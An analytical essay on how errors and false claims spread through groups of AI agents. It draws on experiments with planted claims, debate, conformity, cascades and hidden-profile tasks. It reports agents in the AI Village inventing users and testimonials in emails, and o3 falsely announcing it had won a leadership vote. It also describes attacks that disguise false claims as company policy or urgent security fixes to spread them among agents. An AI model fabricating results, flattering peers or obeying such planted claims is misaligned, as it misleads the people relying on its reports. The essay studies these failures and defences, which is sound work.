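It is tempting to blame this on the group, and Sonnet's message clearly gave the others a false premise. But Tekofsky compared these emails with a later campaign for a puzzle game, where no agent had supplied a false claim to start from. Most of the Claude agents began truthfully and started to invent users and testimonials after five to ten emails. They therefore had a tendency to exaggerate without a peer's error to build on. The shared claim may mainly have determined what they exaggerated about. (Most of the roughly 300 emails in the two campaigns went to addresses that the agents had also invented, so only a few dozen reached anyone.)

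### Errors in a chain of rewrites

In an early experiment reported in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then put each article through a series of rewrites in different styles, such as for teenagers or with humour. After every rewrite, GPT-3.5 tried to answer the questions from the new version, and GPT-4 marked the answers. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent at the start to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite.

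If the loss was steady, each rewrite removed about 6 per cent of the remaining answers. Hammond and colleagues compare this to the children's game of telephone. Both models are now several generations old, so the rate is only of historical interest. The test also treats a missing fact and a false one alike, even though a humorous version for teenagers can leave out a date without misleading anyone. But the design still illustrates a general problem. If a rewriter sees only the latest version, it cannot restore a fact that an earlier version dropped, so the text can only get worse.

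### Two experiments with opposite results

Two studies from 2026 used newer systems and seem to contradict each other. In one, a false claim took over almost every group of agents. In the other, chains of agents removed more error than they added.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a single false claim in groups of three or four agents and recorded how many adopted it. They counted an agent as having adopted the claim if its output stated the claim or depended on it, but not if it mentioned the claim to reject it. The adoption share is the fraction of agents that have adopted the claim at a given step.

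They tested six frameworks, software packages for building groups of agents. Two arranged the agents in a chain, two in a star with a manager at the centre, and two in a shared conversation that every agent could read. The false claim was an outdated but plausible notice that a data source had moved. In five frameworks, every agent adopted the claim in every run. In the sixth, an average of 89 per cent of agents did. Some groups included an agent assigned to review the others' work, but this did not reliably stop the claim from spreading.

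These figures are less alarming than they look, because Xie and colleagues put the notice in the first agent's standing instructions, which agents are meant to follow. In a separate test, they inserted a false claim as an ordinary message, and it rarely reached the final result. The main exception was the framework MetaGPT, where it did so in 47 per cent of runs on mathematics problems. When they presented the same kind of claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, it reached the final result in 77 to 100 per cent of runs in five of the frameworks, and in 32 to 52 per cent in the sixth. Whether an error spreads therefore depends heavily on how authoritative it looks. The name of the empty file in the AI Village may also have made an error look authoritative, though nobody designed it to.

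How far a claim spread also depended on which agent it started with. In the two star arrangements, a claim that began with the manager reached all the agents. A claim that began with an ordinary worker reached 10 per cent of them in one framework and 16 per cent in the other, because a worker's error can reach the rest of the group only if the manager passes it on.

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a formula borrowed from the study of epidemics. Let β be the chance that an agent adopts a claim after one exposure to an adopter, and δ the chance that an adopter drops it again in each round. If s is the probability that a particular agent has adopted the claim, then

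s in the next round = (1 − δ) × s + (1 − s) × (chance that at least one exposure succeeds)

The first term covers agents that keep the claim, and the second covers new adopters. While adopters are still rare, the formula predicts that the claim will spread if

β × ρ > δ

where ρ, the spectral radius, is a number that summarises how strongly the network feeds a message back to its members. In a group of five agents who all read one another, ρ is 4. In a star with a manager and four workers who exchange messages with the manager, it is 2.

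Suppose β is 0.1 and δ is 0.3. In the fully connected group, each adopter exposes four others and produces 0.4 new adopters per round on average. This exceeds the loss of 0.3, so the claim spreads. In the star, the corresponding gain is only 0.2, which is less than the loss, so the claim dies out. Whether the same agents contain or amplify an error can therefore depend on how they are connected.

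The threshold does not detect errors that travel from one end of a one-way chain to the other, because it covers only growth that feeds on itself through loops. When each agent reads only the one before it, ρ is zero, so the formula predicts no growth whatever the agents are like. Yet in Xie and colleagues' own five-agent chain, the adoption share reached 92 per cent.

To estimate β and δ, the researchers had agents pass on a random, meaningless codeword. The agents almost never dropped it, and δ was between 0 and 0.025. But a codeword cannot be false, so there was nothing to correct. The researchers later fitted the formula to records of their attacks with false claims and again found rates of 0.02 or less. This is better evidence that the agents seldom corrected errors, although most of those claims were designed to look authoritative.

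In the chains that Jamshidi and colleagues studied, by contrast, the hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272 over three agents. This score is based on all the factual claims in a text rather than one planted claim. The researchers split each answer into single claims, compared these with reference facts, and had a language model judge whether they were supported. The answers covered ten subjects, including DNA, black holes and the Roman Empire. Every agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers, so a later agent could restore something that the previous one had lost.

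The second agent corrected 35 per cent of the claims that the researchers followed from one agent to the next, made 19 per cent less wrong and made 7 per cent worse. It deleted another 11 per cent, which lowers the hallucination score without correcting anything. It also spoiled or needlessly removed some correct claims, which made up 4 per cent of the total. This helps explain why factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 while the hallucination score improved.

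The factor of 0.644 probably overstates how much the chain helped. The average score at the third position matches the Llama model's average to six decimal places, and the average at the first position matches GPT-5.3's just as closely. This implies that GPT-5.3 always wrote first in the main test and Llama always wrote last. Part of the fall therefore comes from switching to a model that scores better on this measure.

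A separate test that varied the order of the models allows a fairer comparison. GPT-5.3 scored 0.418 on average when it wrote first, and 0.326 or 0.338 when it wrote third, depending on which of the other two models began. Its score was therefore about a fifth lower when it had read two earlier answers, a much smaller reduction than the headline figure. All these chains combined three different models, which may have helped them catch one another's errors.

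### When a chain adds more error than it removes

A simple model shows how both results can be right. The earlier example of agents who each catch 30 per cent of errors left out the fact that agents also make new ones. Let x be the share of claims in a text that are wrong. At each handoff, the next agent turns a correct claim into a wrong one with probability e, and repairs a wrong claim with probability c. The new share is

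x in the next text = x × (1 − c) + (1 − x) × e

The share stops changing when the agents add errors as fast as they repair them, which happens when (1 − x) × e = x × c. Solving this for x gives

x = e / (e + c)

If e and c are both 0.05, the error rate tends towards 50 per cent. If c is 0.5 instead, it tends towards 9 per cent. A chain amplifies error if it starts below its long-run rate and reduces error if it starts above it. The starting rate strongly affects the result of a short chain, but not of a very long one.

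| Share of wrong claims at the start | After three handoffs, c = 0.05 | After three handoffs, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15.0% (factor 7.5) | 8.4% (factor 4.2) |
| 20% | 28.1% (factor 1.4) | 10.1% (factor 0.5) |
| 60% | 57.3% (factor 0.95) | 13.7% (factor 0.2) |

In the right-hand column, the same agents quadruple the error in a good first draft, halve it in a mediocre one and remove most of it from a bad one. The amplification factor therefore depends as much on the first draft as on the agents that follow. If a team improves its first agent, the factor may rise even though the final text gets better. The team may also find that the best change is to remove the later agents.

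Jamshidi and colleagues use a formula of the same form, in which the hallucination score also settles at a fixed level. Their chains started with a score above 0.4 and had agents that repaired many claims, so the formula predicts a fall. Their score is not strictly a share of wrong claims, and chains of three agents are too short to show where it would settle. They planned to test chains of five and seven agents and chains with planted errors, which would have allowed a closer comparison with Xie and colleagues, but they give no results for these.

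The experiments with planted claims are near the opposite extreme. They start with one error, which the agents seldom reject, so c is close to zero. The rewriting experiment with GPT-3.5 is similar, since a rewriter cannot recover a lost fact. When c is zero, the model predicts that every claim will eventually be wrong or missing, however small e is.

The model's main simplification is to give every error the same chance of repair. In practice, agents are much more likely to reject a plain false statement than one that looks like company policy. A chain of agents can therefore lower the average number of errors while still passing on the most convincing ones. In the AI Village, c was effectively zero for the contact list for four days, even though the same agents could correct other mistakes.

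The type of task also affects c. Reid and colleagues point out that errors surface quickly in software because a program can check the output. In long-term planning there is usually no right answer to check against, and early errors compound over every later step. Xie and colleagues tried to measure the effect of delay by correcting a false claim at the second, fourth or sixth step. By then, the error had affected an average of 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of work, respectively. These counts would rise in any case because a later correction leaves more time for the error to spread, so they don't establish the researchers' interpretation that errors grow more resistant to correction. They do show how much work an organisation might have to redo.

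### Ratios that measure different things

Some studies measure how far a disturbance spreads instead of how much error remains in the final text. Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026), in *HARP*, built a simulated financial service with seven specialist agents, including ones for risk, fraud and compliance, and fixed rules that determined the final decision. They ran each request twice from the same starting data, once normally and once with a deliberate change, such as making the risk agent report a lower risk than it had found.

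They then compared the two runs agent by agent. An agent's harm score combined differences in its numbers, wording, named accounts, recommendation and decision to block a request, together with the judgements of two AI systems. Local harm is the sum of these scores for the agents that the researchers had attacked. Global harm is the sum for all the agents that took part. The harm amplification ratio is

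harm amplification = global harm / local harm

When the researchers altered one agent, the ratio averaged 3.91. It was about 1.5 to 1.6 when they altered several agents together, corrupted the information the agents shared, or delayed the attack.

The ratio cannot fall below one, because global harm includes local harm, so it cannot show that a group has reduced an error. It also depends on how many agents the attack targets. If all six agents in a group deviate equally, the ratio is 6 when the attack targets one agent and 2 when it targets three. This probably explains some of the gap between 3.91 and 1.5. Language models also tend to vary their wording between runs, so some of the measured harm may have nothing to do with the attack.

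A high ratio does not mean an attack is dangerous, either. Rahman and colleagues also scored how badly each request went overall, on a scale from 0 to 1. Attacks on a single agent scored 0.18, while delayed attacks scored 0.49 despite their much lower ratio. In one scenario, a defence cut the ratio from 3.4 to 1.5, but only because measured local harm more than doubled while global harm stayed the same. The defence was still useful because it reduced the share of successful attacks from 44 to 6 per cent, but the ratio is a poor measure of that benefit.

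| Study | What it divides | Possible values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamshidi and colleagues | Error score of the last text, by that of the first | Zero upwards | 0.644 |
| Xie and colleagues | Spread from a manager, by spread from a worker | Zero upwards | 6.3 and 10.3 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Deviation of all agents, by that of the attacked agents | One upwards | 1.5 to 3.9 |

These numbers cannot be ranked because the first row concerns the quality of a text, the second the position of an agent, and the third the reach of an attack. A score of 0.644 therefore does not mean that Jamshidi and colleagues' agents were six times safer than the ones in the financial service. None of the numbers measures the damage in the AI Village, which was mainly lost time.

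### Forms, labels and outside checks

A common proposal is to have agents hand over their work in a fixed format instead of free text. MetaGPT's agents already do this. They work in set stages modelled on a human team, and each produces a document for the next. The planted notice still reached every agent, and a plain false message was more successful in MetaGPT than in any other framework tested. A fixed format passes on false entries as reliably as true ones. It may well prevent omissions and misunderstandings, which this experiment did not measure. It also makes entries easier to check, but a person or a program still has to check them.

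Labels that record the source of each claim seem better suited to the contact list. A note on the file saying that Sonnet had created it empty at o3's request, with no original data, might have ended the search on the first day. But the Heifer emails suggest that labels may not be enough. Opus had recorded both the charity's rejection and Sonnet's claim about "social proof" in the same memory file, and it combined them instead of noticing the conflict. Labels also have to survive when an agent summarises its memory, and summaries tend to drop such details.

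Xie and colleagues tested a more forceful version. Their system sits between the agents, splits each message into single claims, compares these with claims it has already confirmed, and sends any contradictions back to the agent that wrote them for correction. In its strictest form, it also checks every uncertain claim against a database and with a language model. This kept the planted error out of the final result in 94 per cent of runs on average. The checks were of little use when the researchers stopped the system from blocking or returning messages. The figure was then 3 per cent, compared with 2 per cent with no protection.

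A less strict form of the system blocks contradictions but passes uncertain claims on with a warning tag. It stopped 89 per cent of errors on average and used about a third as much text processing for each usable result as the strict form. But in one framework it stopped only 58 per cent of the errors that looked like company policy, compared with 85 per cent for the strict form. The researchers built the database themselves, so it may have covered the planted claims better than an ordinary organisation's records would. Asking each agent to review its own message before sending it stopped far fewer errors, at 32 per cent.

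Rahman and colleagues tested a check that compares each agent's answer with its assigned task and the results its tools returned. The check cut the attack's success rate from 71 to 5 per cent when the attack corrupted shared information, and from 58 to 25 per cent when it altered a single agent. However, the check also made the system fail on about a third of harmless requests. A bank might accept that failure rate for large transfers but not for routine questions.

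Checking against outside facts has the clearest advantage when the facts are easy to look up. In the comparison by Jamshidi and colleagues, a single agent without documents had a hallucination score of 0.417 and an accuracy of 0.792. Letting a single agent consult retrieved documents improved both measures, to 0.352 and 0.815. The chain of three agents reduced the hallucination score further, to 0.272, but also reduced accuracy, to 0.769.

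The AI Village had successes of this kind too. During the same season, o3 made up a result, announcing that it had won a public vote on whether it should remain the group's leader. Sonnet counted the votes and found that nine of 13 were against o3, which then stepped down. Two days before the event, when the agents had no confirmed guests, Opus opened the actual sign-up form and found eight sign-ups.

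In both cases there was a record to inspect. The contact list was harder to check because, after each failed search, it could still have been somewhere the agents hadn't looked. Asking where such a claim came from is more useful than continuing to search. Tracing the list back through the empty file would have led to a message from o3 that wasn't based on any actual list.

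## Agents that give up right answers in discussion

When agents have no record to check, such as a tally or sign-up form, they can still test a claim by arguing about it. In multi-agent debate, each agent first answers the question alone. In each later round, it reads the others' answers and reasons, then keeps or changes its own answer. After a fixed number of rounds, a program takes the majority answer, or another model chooses one. In some systems the agents speak in turn, so only the first speaker's first answer is independent of the others.

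Two papers from May 2023 did much to popularize the method: *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, by Du, Li and colleagues, and *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, by Liang, He and colleagues. Both reported that debate improved on ordinary methods. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, describes the usual justification for debate, that peers will object to errors one agent would have made alone.

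Later results conflict. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, cite several studies in which discussion beats working alone or voting, and several others in which it has no effect. What matters is which way agents move when they disagree:

change in accuracy = (share wrong × rate of switching to right) − (share right × rate of switching to wrong)

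If agents are right 80 per cent of the time and abandon one right answer in ten, they lose 8 percentage points of accuracy. Only 20 per cent of their answers were wrong to begin with, so they must correct 40 per cent of those to make up the loss. Accurate agents therefore lose more from a tendency to switch answers than inaccurate ones do.

### Peers who push a wrong answer

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after hearing a group of actors give the same wrong answer. Many went along with the group. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports similar behavior in language models that passed a simple visual test alone but then confidently gave wrong answers under peer pressure.

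Two 2025 studies established the pattern for text. According to Reid et al., Weng et al. found substantial conformity across a range of leading models, and Zhu et al. found that an agent's confidence in its first answer strongly predicts whether it will conform later. *Herd Behavior* (2025) adds that an agent's likelihood of conforming also depends on the gap between its own confidence and the confidence it perceives in its peers.

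Conformity seems more reasonable given its link with confidence. If an agent yields only when it is unsure, and its confidence is a fair guide to its accuracy, most of the answers it gives up will be wrong. Yielding becomes a problem when a peer sounds sure but is wrong.

In an experiment by Shehata and Li (2026), a single model read a text stating that named peer models had already agreed on a wrong answer. alphasignalai reports in *How LLMs Compute the Right Answer, Then Match the Swarm's Wrong One* that accuracy fell from 100 to 23 per cent in one setting, although a score for the validity of the model's internal reasoning still averaged 68 per cent. In another setting, GPT-5.4 fell from 98 to 10 per cent when the prompt named a single Claude model as auditor. But GPT-5.4 had stopped doing the task rather than copying the wrong answer, so a fall in accuracy alone doesn't prove conformity.

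### False memories

Xu, An and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed figures in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*. They study what they call the Mandela effect, after the many people who wrongly remember that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s (he died in 2013). They put 4,838 multiple-choice questions to 13 models, first alone and then after a conversation in which other agents argued for a plausible wrong answer.

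The researchers report how often each model was wrong before and after the conversation, and how many of its right answers turned wrong. The last column of the table, calculated from these figures, shows how often wrong answers turned right for six of the models.

| Model | Wrong when alone | Wrong after the conversation | Right answers that turned wrong | Wrong answers that turned right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
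| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20% | 29% | 15% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 36% | 27% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 50% | 40% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 56% | 46% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 63% | 61% | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25% | 69% | 67% | 25% |

Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy fell by 8 points even though it was slightly more likely to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one, because it started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones. The corrections are a little odd, since nobody in the conversation argued for the right answer. Some may be ordinary variation from asking a model the same question twice.

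Ability alone does not explain which models keep their right answers. Qwen3-235B started with about as many right answers as GPT-4o but gave up far more of them. Size did not help within the Qwen family either, where the models with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters each gave up 67 to 69 per cent of their right answers.

In a more elaborate version, the researchers gave five peers different parts to play. One stated the wrong answer, another added invented details, a third agreed loudly, a fourth posed as an expert, and the last expressed doubt and then let the others persuade it. Across the 13 models, the average share of right answers that turned wrong was 57 per cent, up from 50 per cent when the peers simply repeated the wrong answer.

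To test whether the error lasts, Xu, An and colleagues had each model briefly summarise the conclusions of the simpler conversation. They then asked the question again with only that summary as background. The average loss of right answers was 39 per cent, so most of the effect remained. GPT-5 lost only 3 per cent, and it made fewer errors overall than when it had answered alone.

The corresponding figures for the version with roles are inconsistent. GPT-5 was reportedly wrong on 39 per cent of questions in that test, but it had been wrong on only 18 per cent when alone and had lost less than 2 per cent of its right answers. Its error rate should therefore be 19 per cent at most. Several other models' figures have the same problem, so the long-term results with roles are best ignored.

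"Collective" also overstates what the experiment measures, because the researchers scripted the peers and only one agent in each conversation could change its answer. The results show how an agent responds when its peers unanimously give a wrong answer, but not how often a group of unscripted agents would come to agree on one.

### Majorities, leaders and first speakers

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated groups of agents with jobs to do and a decision to reach. In one simulation, agents discussed a question over several rounds under a moderator. The majority's view prevailed even when the moderator's starting view explicitly opposed it, and the majority gradually overrode agents with relevant expertise. In another simulation, the researchers marked one agent as an authority. Later agents consistently dropped plans that met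 the required standards and followed the authority instead.

The two effects should be compared with different baselines. If most of the agents start out wrong, a vote without discussion would also fail, so discussion has only failed to correct the error. Deference to a leader is worse because one agent's error can override several agents who would have voted correctly.

Speaking order gives an agent influence even when it has no title. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) put one strong model and two copies of a weaker one through four rounds of debate in a fixed order. They formed ten such teams from seven models and gave them 798 questions in science, mathematics and other subjects. They varied only whether the strong model spoke before or after the two weaker ones.

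When the strong model spoke last, it won fewer disagreements and the team's accuracy was lower. The researchers compared the answer each side gave alone with the team's final answer, so that early remarks in the debate could not distort the starting positions. About 45 per cent of questions involved a real disagreement that one side won.

Discussion may still have helped these teams. Two copies of one model, run without randomness, will nearly always give the same first answer and so outvote the strong model when it disagrees. Discussion improves on that vote whenever the strong model persuades the copies, though putting the strong model last reduces this gain.

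### Is sycophancy the cause?

Reid and colleagues suggest that agents conform to each other because they learned sycophancy in training. If so, models should also give way to users, and there is fairly good evidence that they do. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which assistants trained on human preferences dropped correct answers after a user expressed doubt. Human raters reward agreement, so this training teaches models to agree.

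The claim that the same habit also governs how agents treat each other is mostly an inference. If it does, people should sway a model more than other models do. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) tested this by attributing the same unanimous answers to friends, human experts or other language models, and human experts did carry more weight than models. However, a model with no tendency to please people might also give more weight to experts, because they are usually right.

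Mansuri and colleagues provide a better test of whether agents conform only out of politeness. In each round, they collected the agent's public answer, then asked it the same question separately and told it that nobody would see the reply. An agent that was only being polite would agree with the group in public but keep its own answer in private.

Some agents did this. GPT-4o-mini's public and private answers often differed. Models that reason at length before answering behaved differently: they voiced disagreement more often, but when they did go along with the majority, their private answers usually moved too. Switching the reasoning off in the same model made this less common. Whatever is happening there, it looks more like persuasion than good manners. (Mansuri and colleagues do not claim that the private answer is what the model "really believes", and a sycophantic habit could affect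 that answer as well.)

### Cascades among rational agents

A group can abandon good evidence even when no member is trying to please the others. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed this in 1992 with a model of people who choose in turn. According to *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a review of the work that followed, an information cascade occurs when an agent's best choice no longer depends on its own private information.

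Suppose agents take turns deciding whether a claim is true. Each has a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time, and can see earlier agents' choices but not their signals. If the evidence is balanced, the agent tosses a coin. *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) attributes this rule to the original model.

The first agent follows its signal. The second agent makes the same choice if its own signal agrees, and otherwise tosses a coin. If both choose "true" and the third agent's signal points to "false", that signal cancels out the first agent's. The second agent's choice is weaker evidence, since it may have come from a coin toss, but it still makes "true" more likely. The third agent therefore chooses "true" against its own signal. All later agents also choose "true", whatever their own signals, because the third agent would have chosen "true" either way and so its choice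 gives them no new information.

The chance that the first two agents are both right is

0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½) = 0.595

and the chance that both are wrong is

0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) = 0.195

In the remaining 21 per cent of cases they disagree, their choices cancel out, and the next pair begins afresh. A cascade therefore starts sooner or later, and the chance that it is a wrong one is

0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195) = 0.247

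A line of a thousand rational agents is wrong about 25 per cent of the time, because the information held by agents after the first few goes unused. One agent alone is wrong 30 per cent of the time, a vote among three independent agents 22 per cent, and a vote among eleven about 8 per cent.

The agreement is also much weaker evidence than it looks. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* explains that when votes are independent, each adds its own weight of evidence, measured on a logarithmic scale. With eleven unanimous independent votes of this quality, the odds that the answer is right would be about 11,000 to 1, but they would be 3 to 1 if the agents had chosen in turn.

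### Where language models depart from the theory

Language models depart from cascade theory in several ways, and these departures don't all affect cascades in the same direction. *Steering the Herd* (2025) found that models underreact to private signals that support what they already believe and overreact to signals that contradict it. As a result, the public evidence has to be stronger before they ignore their own signals. This should make cascades rarer and help later agents, since an agent that follows its own signal reveals it to them.

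In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic laboratory studies of herding in financial decisions, with language models in place of people. The models herded less than people do and relied mainly on their private information.

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) found that agents were generally far more susceptible to herding than people. They followed the design of the Music Lab, an experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs, with or without information about each song's popularity. Large populations of agents recommended songs, and some could see how many recommendations each song had already received. Seeing those counts led to runaway successes that had less and less to do with a song's appeal. The agents' cascades were also less likely than people's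 to correct themselves.

The tasks probably explain some of the difference. A trader in Hansen and Lee's experiments has a definite private signal and can calculate with it. An agent asked about an unfamiliar song has only a vague preference, and the counts are the clearest numbers it can see. Most agent work falls between the two, but an open-ended judgement about a plan or a design seems closer to the song task.

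Cascades among AI agents can also be harder to break than cascades among rational agents. Rational agents know that a cascade may depend on the signals of one or two people, so a little public information can break it, as *A Bayesian model of information cascades* (2021) notes. The agents in the AI Village received plenty of public information about their contact list but kept looking for the list.

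Agents in a debate also exchange reasons, which the theory leaves out. Reasons could help a lot, because a sound argument shows later agents the evidence behind a choice, but they help less if agents attend to only some of them. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and Xiong, 2026) shows in a simplified mathematical model that when agents concentrate on a few of the messages they receive, the group's information stays below a fixed limit however many agents join. The limit disappears when agents spread their attention widely, but only if influence runs both ways and every agent has the same number of connections.

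### How much a vote achieves without discussion

The strongest counterargument is that discussion makes little difference on average. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) attribute most of debate's gain to the final vote. Estornell and Liu (2024) had also analysed debate mathematically. Mansuri and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that, if the agents are all alike and nothing draws them towards the correct answer, discussion amounts to averaging and often fails to correct the group's initial errors.

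For example, suppose three of five agents are right, and each agent adopts the answer of a randomly chosen member of the group. Some agents switch from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, but the expected number of right answers is still three, and it remains three after every later round. The number of right answers is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. On this view, a study that counts only the switches from right to wrong will make a discussion look harmful even if it does no harm on average.

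But the group's result can change even if the agents' average accuracy does not. Suppose five agents are each right 70 per cent of the time, independently of one another.

| What the agents do | How often the group is right |
|---|---|
| Vote without discussion | 84% |
| All adopt the majority's answer, then vote | 84% |
| Keep copying randomly chosen members until all agree, then vote | 70% |

In the last row, each agent is as accurate as before, but the group has lost all the accuracy it gained from voting. Real debates last only a few rounds, so the loss would usually be smaller. The group can beat 84 per cent only if agents are more easily persuaded by right answers than by wrong ones.

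Right answers seem to spread when agents discuss mathematics. *Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026) studied more than 10,000 communities of agents that exchanged messages and revised their opinions. Communication raised their accuracy on mathematics questions, and in the model that Zou fitted to the conversations, agents with the correct answer influenced the others most. This is plausible because a proof is easier to check than to find. The result is also good evidence against a general claim that discussion makes groups less accurate.

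The results are worse on hard problems, where Bertalanič and Fortuna, in *The Cost of Consensus*, found that debate among copies of one model often did worse than a single copy correcting its own work. They blame sycophancy and the collapse of the group into agreement. The single copy was the easiest baseline to beat, since it had no peers or vote to help it.

### When dissent can rescue a group

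Mansuri and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results. They consider the worst case, in which only a few agents are right, and ask whether that minority grows. This depends on three rates. An agent that disagrees with the visible majority hides its view and states the majority's answer with probability c. An agent that does this also privately adopts the majority's answer with probability a. The third rate, γ, is how much more often agents who see dissent move towards the right answer than away from it.

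A correct minority gains supporters through dissent that its members voice and loses them when they conform. It grows if

(1 − c) × γ > c × a

which means that c must be below a critical value:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

If a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, c* is about 0.55. When agents hide 30 per cent of their disagreements, the left side of the first formula is 0.42 and the right side is 0.15, so the truth can spread. When they hide 80 per cent, the values are 0.12 and 0.40, and the minority dies out. The same agents can therefore correct a group's error in one setting and fail to correct it in another, which roughly matches the pattern in the literature.

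The researchers estimated these rates for nine models in August and September 2026, using tasks in which each agent held only part of the evidence. On their own task and two of the three outside tests, discussion helped less the further a team was above its critical value. On the other outside test, agents who reconsidered tended to move away from the right answer. Dissent does not help there, because it prompts agents with correct answers to doubt them.

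They also forced the rate of hidden dissent to its extremes in four models. When agents always conformed, the gain from discussion almost vanished. When they never did, only GPT-4o-mini benefited. The other three, including the much newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answers in public and in private. For models like these, a campaign against polite silence would be aimed at a problem they hardly have. (All the teams used copies of one model and a rigid message format without free argument, so mixed teams might behave differently.)

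### What the remedies achieve

In the cascade model, hiding earlier choices until everyone has answered cuts the error rate of eleven agents from about 25 to 8 per cent. The first round of a normal debate is already blind, so the operator only has to keep those answers and compare them with the final ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* suggests also testing whether an agent would have voted differently without its neighbours' messages, and giving less weight to votes that would have changed.

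A blind vote cannot make up for evidence that misleads everyone. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents read a shared feed of true fragments that together suggested a false rumour. More than half accepted the rumour under a majority vote. A judge with access to the original material did no better. Agents could give different explanations that relied on the same unverified connection, so a record of which connections an agent had added would be more useful here than another round of voting.

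Rotating the speaking order should at least stop one agent from dominating every decision, since the experiment by Xu, Hooi and Qiao implies that order affects accuracy. If the operator knows which model is strongest, letting it speak first is better than rotating, because that model did better when it spoke first. Having all the agents answer at once avoids the problem of speaking order but creates a smaller one with reading order. Xu, Hooi and Qiao cite a study from the same year in which viewpoints that appeared later in the agents' prompts had more influence, so the messages within each prompt need shuffling too.

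Reid and colleagues recommend adding an agent whose job is to disagree, but they give no figure for its effect. The closest measurements come from agents told to be less agreeable or to answer honestly, rather than to disagree. In the setting where the strong model spoke last, Xu, Hooi and Qiao found that telling agents to be less agreeable raised accuracy most when only the strong model received the instruction. Mansuri and colleagues found that telling agents to answer honestly reduced hidden dissent and increased the gain from discussion, while an instruction that praised cohesion increased hidden dissent.

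Both results suggest that telling agents to defend their own conclusions works better than assigning one agent to always disagree, because that agent will oppose right answers as readily as wrong ones. Whether its opposition helps depends on γ. An operator can estimate γ by running the agents on a few hundred questions with known answers and counting how often they switch from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

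*Training and warnings.* Xu, An and colleagues tried training agents further and prompting them to hold on to what they knew and question their sources. These defences cut the false-memory effect by 74 per cent on average, the largest measured benefit of any remedy here. But the peers were wrong in every conversation, so an agent that ignored them completely would have scored perfectly, even though it would be useless in a debate. A fair test would also include peers who are right.

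Reid and colleagues suggest cutting or summarising long discussions because false consensus tends to build up over several rounds. The false-memory experiment gives some idea of the benefit. When the peers were gone and a summary replaced the full conversation, 12 of the 13 models gave up fewer right answers. The share given up fell from 27 to 3 per cent for GPT-5, but only from 53 to 49 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The exception was Llama 3.1-8B, which gave up 62 per cent of its right answers after the full conversation and 85 per cent after reading its own summary.

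## Groups that miss what one member knows

A group can end a discussion with a wrong answer even when one member had the right one at the start. It can also fail when no member starts with the right answer but the members together know every fact needed to find it. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, the psychologists Stasser and Titus (1985) studied this second failure by designing what researchers now call a hidden-profile task. The facts that every member knows favour a wrong option. Other facts make a different option the best one, but each of these is known to only one member.

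Suppose three agents must choose between two job candidates, Cole and Rivera, and every fact counts equally.

| Fact | Favours | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years in the trade | Cole | All three agents |
| Confident interview | Cole | All three agents |
| Can start on Monday | Cole | All three agents |
| Relevant degree | Rivera | All three agents |
| Former employer would rehire her | Rivera | Agent 1 |
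| No errors in the work sample | Rivera | Agent 2 |
| Has run a similar project | Rivera | Agent 3 |

Each agent knows three facts favouring Cole and two favouring Rivera, so each prefers Cole. In the full list, four facts favour Rivera and three favour Cole. A blind vote would choose Cole unanimously, so the useful baseline here is one agent with all the facts.

Sharing only some of the facts may not help. If agent 1 mentions the former employer, the other two agents know three facts in favor of each candidate, and agent 1 still prefers Cole. If agent 2 then mentions the work sample, agent 3 knows all the facts and switches to Rivera, but the candidates are tied for the other two agents. Those two will not prefer Rivera until agent 3 mentions the project.

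A hidden profile fits the term "collective blind spot" more strictly than any of the earlier cases. The group has the knowledge that would correct its mistake but does not use it, whereas models with a common weakness lack that knowledge. No member can see the mistake from its own facts. Testing the agents one at a time would find nothing wrong, because each draws the right conclusion from what it knows.

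### What people do

Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every student had read the full profiles, 83 per cent of groups chose the candidate with the most good points. When the researchers divided the information among the members, 18 per cent of groups chose that candidate. The researchers had warned every student that other members might have information he or she lacked.

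In the version designed to unite the students behind one weaker candidate, discussion raised that candidate's support from 61 per cent to 75 per cent. Seven groups with divided information chose the best candidate, but each included at least two students who had preferred that candidate before the discussion. There is therefore little sign that any group found the right answer by pooling what its members knew.

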